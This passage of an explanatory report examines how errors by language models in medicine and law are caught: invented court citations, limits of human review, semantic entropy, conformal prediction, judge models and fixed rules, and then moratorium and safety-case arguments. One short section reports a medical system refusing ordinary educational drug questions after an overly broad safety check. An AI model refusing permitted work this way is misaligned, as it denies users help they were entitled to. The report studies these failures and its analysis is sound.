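Newer models may ask better questions, and people with real symptoms may describe them more fully than people acting out a scenario. The experiment's finding about simulated patients is more likely to hold. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, the results were better and only weakly matched those of real people. MAI-DxO's results also come from simulated patients, so its hospital trial is an important check on them.

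### Invented cases in court

Court filings show how review fails outside experiments. Few filings are safety-critical, but the lawyer who signs one is responsible for its contents, and looking up a cited case is usually quick. The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a penalty of $5,000.

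Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American cases in it, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

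The number of cases per quarter may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, which fits Queen and Zou's results on invented citations. But the recent figures are probably incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 1,390 cases listed for 2026 from the November total leaves 944 for earlier years. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise in the same way.

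Calculating an error rate from these counts would require the total number of filings that people prepared with AI. Nobody knows that total, or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The database has 1,273 cases from the first three quarters of 2026. If people filed a million AI-assisted documents in that period, about one in 800 led to a case. If they filed 20 million, it was about one in 16,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing while the number of cases falls, the error rate is falling faster than the number of cases. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

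British counts of cases involving AI differ mainly because they cover different things. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports at least 25 cases in 2026 from a search of published judgments, including some in which AI use was undisclosed but no law was invented. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases across the whole UK.

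Even senior lawyers have missed such errors. In a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, apparently after an AI answer appeared in an internet search. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an American case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and, without reading the result, filed a version that still contained seven invented or misrepresented quotations.

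The clerk's review worked, but nobody reviewed the correction. These lawyers had the skill to check and risked a penalty if they didn't, so making a professional responsible for the output is not enough. In court, the opposing side also has a strong reason to look up every case, but in most hospitals nobody has a similar reason to check a summary against the patient's file.

### What makes review work

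Reviewers need enough time. Checking 40 summaries at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours, so a doctor who signs that many in a day between appointments isn't reviewing them. A hospital that wants the summaries reviewed has to set this time aside, even if that uses up most of the time the tool saves. But time alone is not enough. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 75 minutes for six cases, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

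Reviewers should also form their own judgement before they see the model's. A doctor can ask a patient about allergies before opening the model's summary, and engineers can write their own hazard list before reading the model's. They can then check the output against their own work, and the engineers still learn from the exercise, as Alexander wants.

The evidence for this order of work is mixed. In a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues with 70 American clinicians, those who saw a language model's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. A control group with conventional resources scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%, so the trial mainly measured how well clinicians use good advice. It was not designed to show which order better protects them from bad advice.

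Visible sources make false statements easier to catch. If each line of a summary links to the page it came from, a doctor who reads "no known allergies" can check whether anyone asked, though links don't reveal omissions. The source has to exist independently of the model, unlike the copies that ChatGPT produced in Mata v. Avianca. The marked X-rays in Jabbour and colleagues' study suggest that an explanation of how a program reached its answer is a poor substitute for a source. Output from specialist products needs checking too. By Vaquill's count, roughly 30 to 40 of the entries for American lawyers name a tool sold to the legal profession.

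Finally, reviewers have to be good at the task themselves to catch errors. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group gave the correct rating 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%, so experience helped, but even the most experienced group got most of these cases wrong.

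Reviewers may lose skill if they rarely work without the machine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop. Still, a hospital would be wise to have its doctors handle some cases without AI.

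A hospital can test its reviewers by adding known errors to the summaries they check. If they catch all 60 planted errors, the hospital can use the 3/n formula to claim that they miss at most about 5% of errors of that kind. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, and the hospital must correct every altered summary before anyone uses it to treat a patient.

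## Can safeguards make up for these limits, or should models be kept out?

People miss errors in a model's output even when they have time to look for them. Developers therefore add automatic safeguards, which can block an answer, remove part of it or send it to an expert. These safeguards protect against some kinds of error better than others. A fixed dose limit can stop a tenfold overdose, but it would not detect an allergy missing from a patient's summary.

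### Asking the same question several times

Disagreement between a model's repeated answers is a sign of guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this disagreement in three steps:

1. Software puts the question to the model about ten times.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.
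3. It calculates the entropy from p_i, the share of the answers in group i:

entropy = −Σ p_i × log p_i

The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as their meanings diverge. A system can abstain when the entropy is high. Across 30 combinations of older models and tests, the method ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for a version that ignored meaning. The method can wrongly flag correct answers, for instance when some give a full date and others only the year.

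In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each. They then measured how much the answers to each question varied in meaning (its semantic entropy). When the system answered only questions with an entropy of 0.3 or less, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%. Wrong answers fell from about 341 to 79, but right answers also fell, from 365 to 255, because the system declined more than half the questions.

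The questions the system still answered were mostly easy. Of these 334 questions, 294 were about the type of scan, the plane or the organ shown. Of 125 questions about abnormalities in the image, the system answered 11 and got 4 right. The threshold was also fairly loose. If a model gives one answer nine times and another six times, the entropy is 0.29 (using base-10 logarithms), which is low enough for the system to answer.

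The method does worse on some newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested standard semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 with seven sets of questions. It scored between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Across the models they studied, all the sampled answers fell into a single group in 39% to 99% of hallucinations, depending on the questions, which made the entropy zero.

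Part of the problem was that the software grouped answers by comparing their embeddings, and two financial summaries that differ in one figure can have nearly identical embeddings. A version that measured degrees of similarity scored 0.75 on those summaries, against 0.49 for the standard one. Token probabilities can also help, because a model may repeat a wrong answer while assigning its words only moderate probability. A detector based mainly on them scored between 0.56 and 0.81 on GPT-5.4. Neither method detects an error that the model makes every time with high confidence.

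Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar weakness across 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Agreement among a model's answers was a weak guide to whether they were right, and it was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models. A hospital that upgrades to a more consistent model could therefore get less protection from this safeguard.

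### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee, which semantic entropy lacks. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to the text that models write. A hospital could use it like this:

1. Collect n questions that resemble real use. Split the model's answers into single claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
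2. Have a program score how well the evidence supports each claim.
3. For each question, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true.
4. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate.
5. In use, delete every claim that does not score above this threshold.

The result is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

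With 99 questions and an α of 10%, the hospital takes the 90th threshold. An α of 0.1% requires at least 999 questions, because with fewer the position is past the end of the list and the only safe output is a blank one. That is far fewer than the 3,000 clean trials the 3/n formula requires, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average, both over the sets of questions the hospital might have collected and over patients. The threshold from the hospital's own set may therefore be too low, and the error rate can be much higher for patients with unusual records.

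Mohri and Hashimoto reached guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. Even at 90%, one output in ten may contain a false claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that stricter levels often left little or nothing of the answer. An empty answer counts as true, so a system can meet the guarantee without being useful.

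The filter can only delete claims, so it cannot restore an allergy that the model left out. It can also create an omission. If a summary correctly mentions a penicillin allergy but the scoring program cannot find the old letter that supports it, the filter may delete that critical information.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration questions and the real ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could have come from the same pool in any order. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Chen and colleagues set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model. The share of fully true outputs fell below the target, most of all on mathematics problems. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee,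 but many more answers were empty.

Even a change of settings can break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the temperature and quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory) while keeping the model and questions the same. Across eight models, tests that used the same settings as calibration could substantially overstate the system's reliability under different settings. A hospital would have to recalibrate after any such change.

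### A second model as judge

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a model judge on correct clinical notes and copies that each contained one planted error. The judges gave the flawed copy the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission (chance is 50%). Rewording the prompt or averaging eight scores did not make the judges usable for finding omissions.

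Breaking the task into smaller questions worked better. The judge first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes. If 50 notes in 1,000 lacked an important fact, this judge would flag about 18 of them and miss the other 32, and it would also flag about 59 correct notes. The main tests ran without extended reasoning, so a judge with more computing time might do better. The researchers' company uses such judges commercially.

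*OmitEHR* (2026) describes another program for finding omissions, this time in summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions it found in each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the omissions, compared with 33.2% for a set of judges based on GPT-5-mini. Most of the program's warnings were therefore worth reading, but the review did not measure how many omissions it missed.

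Clegg and colleagues designed a more elaborate system to test whether judges could support a safety claim. One model plays an anaesthetist and writes a risk report before an operation. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write reports from the same record. A judge compares the anaesthetist's report with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100. Coverage of risks counts for 30%, critical items for 30%, correctness for 20%, and the order of priorities and recommended actions for 10% each.

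If the anaesthetist's report misses one critical item, its score for critical items can be at most 0.4. A report that is otherwise perfect would still get

30 + 0.4 × 30 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 82

which the system would class as medium agreement. To stop a good average from hiding a dangerous gap, the system also caps the total at 69 after such a miss and sends the case to a person.

This works only if the specialist's report contains the missing item. If both models overlook a patient's old bleomycin treatment, their reports may agree and nobody gets an alert. Clegg and colleagues point out this weakness but give no error rates for the system. They also warn that a judge's explanation of its score is not evidence that it calculated the score that way, so ordinary code should do the calculation.

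### Several models instead of one

A hospital could ask models from different companies the same question and use the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

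Unanimous agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right about 90.9% of them. With independent errors, they would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The items ask whether one sentence follows from another, and people disagree about many of them too, so unanimous answers may be more accurate on questions with clear answers. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the models' combined accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors.

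Kim and colleagues found an extreme case in which two older models, one from Google and the other from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. No public information links the two models.

A second model can still help flag possible errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the wording of one model's answer is according to a second model. In most of its comparisons, this detected errors better than semantic entropy did. The models were small, though, and the second was often much more accurate than the first, in which case it might be simpler to use only the second. When two good models disagree, it is safer to send the case to a person than to add a third model and count votes.

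### Fixed rules

Ordinary software can limit what a system does, whatever the model writes. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a model that proposes insulin doses but cannot send commands to the pump. Fixed code checks each proposal before any insulin is delivered. If the patient's blood sugar is below 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, the code blocks any extra dose. If a dose would take the insulin active in the body above the patient's safe limit, the code reduces the dose to stay within that limit.

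Rules that cap the dose can prevent the worst overdoses, but a dose within the limit may still be wrong. If the patient needs 2 units, the limit is 6 and the model proposes 20 (invented figures), the patient gets 6. An upper limit also doesn't correct a dose that is too small.

Fixed rules can also govern text. Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, explain that software can restrict a model's choice of tokens so that its output always follows a required structure, such as a form with an allergy field. This guarantees that the field exists, but not that its contents are true. Retrieval, examples in the prompt and written-out reasoning can make false contents less likely but can't rule them out.

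Checking a rule about meaning requires a model to read the text first. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians defined four safety checks for mental-health chatbots. A model extracts facts from each reply, and code applies the rules to sixteen facts. The researchers formally verified that the rules are consistent with one another. They compared this system with a judge that used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, and the same written rules. In 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis-line number or similar resource, the judge required the chatbot to add one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether such a resource was there, it answered yes for 54 of those 55. The rule system cannot make this mistake if the extracted facts are right, but a formal proof about the rules does not cover errors in the facts.

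A rule that is too broad can do harm. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system that checks drugs against a patient's condition before it writes a document, such as a leaflet. When its developers applied the check to every kind of task, the system began refusing educational questions that mentioned drugs, so its score fell by 13.8 points in a 50-sample trial.

Someone also has to decide what happens when a rule blocks the output. Tetteh and colleagues built a hazard-analysis tool that will not produce a PDF or send an email while its checks show errors, unless an engineer records a reason for overriding them. The engineer can always read and repair the draft. The checks look for faults such as vague wording and unverified standards, so a clear, well-formatted report that omits a fatal hazard would pass.

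### From draft to patient

A common design combines several of these safeguards. A model drafts a prescription, fixed code checks the dose, and an expert reviews the cases in which repeated answers disagree. The 71-year-old woman with pneumonia shows how an error can pass through all three stages:

1. The model overlooks the letter about her penicillin allergy and proposes 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day.
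2. The code finds that the dose is within the limits. It also compares the drug with her allergy list, but the list is empty because the allergy appears only in the letter.
3. Software asks the model nine more times and gets amoxicillin every time. The entropy is zero, so the prescription does not go to the expert.

Each safeguard has worked as designed. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen to 10,000 prescriptions if 200 of the drafts contain an error. It assumes that the repeated answers send 40 of the 50 inconsistent errors to the expert, who catches 90% of them.

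| Error in the draft | Number | Stopped by code | Stopped by expert | Reaches a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose outside the limits | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong dose within the limits, answers vary | 50 | 0 | 36 | 14 |
| Wrong dose within the limits, answers agree | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overlooked allergy or other omission, answers agree | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| All errors | 200 | 60 | 36 | 104 |

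The error rate falls from one prescription in 50 to about one in 96. If 5% of the correct drafts also produce varying answers, the expert has to read 530 prescriptions to stop 36 errors. A perfect expert would stop only four more, because most of the remaining errors are never sent for expert review. The hospital would gain more from a separate search of old letters for allergies, or from having the expert review every prescription for a high-risk drug.

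Real pharmacies can use a stricter version, in which a pharmacist checks every prescription, including those that look certain. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* studies a system that works this way and helps staff enter the directions for taking a drug. The system is meant to reduce near misses, which are errors that staff catch before they reach the patient. A drop in near misses needs careful interpretation, because the number also falls if pharmacists start to trust the system and catch fewer errors.

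Some evidence supports pairing models with human experts. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* says that models still fall short of pharmacists, but it cites a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which a model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

### The case for a moratorium

In the 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings argues that no safeguard is good enough yet. Cummings wants to keep generative AI, which includes language models, out of weapons until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have access to realistic test sites. The paper extends the same restriction to every system that could directly or indirectly cause injury or death.

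Cummings accepts that hallucinations will never disappear, but argues that engineers cannot protect people from failures without knowing the conditions that cause them. If shadows in tunnels made a self-driving car detect objects that were not there, engineers could give it brighter headlights. Nobody can yet list the conditions that make language models hallucinate. Human supervision does not solve the problem in a weapon, because operators have too little time and false information soon overwhelms them.

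Cummings also notes that military drones had 30 years of development before their first deployment, while language models reached the market about six years after the research that Cummings treats as their starting point. Without a long period of testing before release, a technology is tested on the public.

Much of the paper's evidence comes from GPT-4, a 2023 model. This includes a success rate of about 12% on planning tasks and hallucination rates of 28.6% in scientific writing and 58% on legal questions. Some of the paper's claims are out of date, such as the claim that models cannot do mathematics reliably. But better average performance does not remove the main objection, because Pawar and colleagues' results suggest that a newer model's errors can still be very hard to predict.

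Cummings's paper itself contains the best argument against a complete ban. Self-driving cars sometimes brake for objects that do not exist, and nobody knew how common this was until the cars were on public roads. A technology may therefore never become safe enough to use if it is tested only in the laboratory. To address this, Cummings proposes building large physical test ranges and funding a national research programme on hallucinations. However, a test range can reproduce a battlefield or a street more easily than the records of a million patients.

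The definition is also broad. An error in a hazard list can indirectly lead to a death, so the moratorium would cover a model that suggests hazards to engineers who have already written their own list. The case for a ban is much stronger for a model that acts within seconds, before anyone can check its output, such as one that controls a weapon or decides whether to open a relief valve.

### Bounded use with a safety case

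Other engineers would allow a model to do a narrow task if its operator can present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The question is then whether the model's errors can lead to harm in that hospital or plant. A safety case for patient summaries might include these claims (an invented outline):

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
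|---|---|---|
| Known allergies always reach the doctor | Code copies the allergy list into every summary | The allergy is only in an old letter |
| The model rarely omits allergies recorded in letters | No omissions in tests on 300 such patients, so a rate of at most about 1% | Letters from other hospitals look different |
| The hospital uses the version it tested | Software records the version and settings | The vendor changes the model without changing its name |
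| Doctors notice most remaining errors | They caught planted errors in a trial | They check less carefully on busy days |

This approach lets someone challenge each claim separately. If the second one fails, the hospital knows it needs a better search of old letters. The hospital can also withdraw the tool when a claim stops being true.

Clegg and colleagues explain why omissions are hard to fit into such an argument. The operator has to show either that omissions will rarely occur or that they will not contribute to a known hazard. Neither is easy to show for a patient summary, and an operator who claims that a judge will catch omissions needs evidence that it can. Results from Fox and colleagues suggest that most current judges cannot catch them.

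Critics can also object that people who want a system approved may write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer with the power to refuse approval is therefore as important as the safety case.

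### The cost of waiting

Keeping a model out can also kill people if the model would have made fewer dangerous errors than the staff. Suppose doctors overlook a dangerous drug interaction in 500 patients a year, and a tool would reduce this to 300 (invented figures). A two-year delay would then expose 400 more patients to a dangerous interaction. Nobody would attribute these cases to the delay, because they would look like ordinary medical errors.

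This argument is sound if the tool really is better in practice, which is often the uncertain part. If there is a 30% chance that the tool would lead to 900 such errors a year instead of 300, the expected number is

0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 900 = 480

and almost all of the expected benefit is gone. Much of the evidence that models outperform doctors comes from simulated patients and written cases, so that kind of doubt is reasonable.

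A limited trial risks much less harm than either a ban or a full release. If 5% of hospitals used the tool for six months, they could expect about 7 errors if it works and 22 if it does not, compared with about 12 without it. The worst outcome in this example would therefore be about ten additional errors. The trial would probably reveal a large increase in errors, but it would be too small to confirm a benefit, so a larger trial would have to follow.

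The argument is also weaker for tasks that ordinary software already does well. If a relief valve opens reliably without a language model, leaving the model out causes no deaths.

### What regulators require

Existing rules are closer to bounded use than to a moratorium. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, as many medical devices do. The Act also lists high-risk purposes, including triaging emergency patients and keeping water, gas and electricity supplies safe. Developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, keep logs, state its accuracy in the instructions and make it possible for people to oversee and stop it. The Act specifically mentions that overseers need to be aware of automation bias. The rules for the listed purposes were originally due to apply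 from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can review the basis for each recommendation themselves rather than rely mainly on the software. Links from a summary to the patient's record help meet this condition. Makers of regulated devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve planned changes in advance if they describe the changes and how they will test them. This process suits small updates better than replacing one language model with another. Clegg and colleagues expect that a working version of their anaesthesia system would count as a medical device and need a full safety audit.

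European and American guidance for large aircraft says that a failure with catastrophic consequences should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No feasible amount of testing could show that a language model meets that standard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

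British nuclear sites operate under licences that require safety cases. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published joint principles for AI, which are guidance and not a separate set of binding rules. One of Clegg and colleagues' examples of a critical task is updating the schedules that control when work crews may enter parts of a nuclear site. A British operator using a model for this would have to show what prevents an error in the schedule from sending a crew into a dangerous area.
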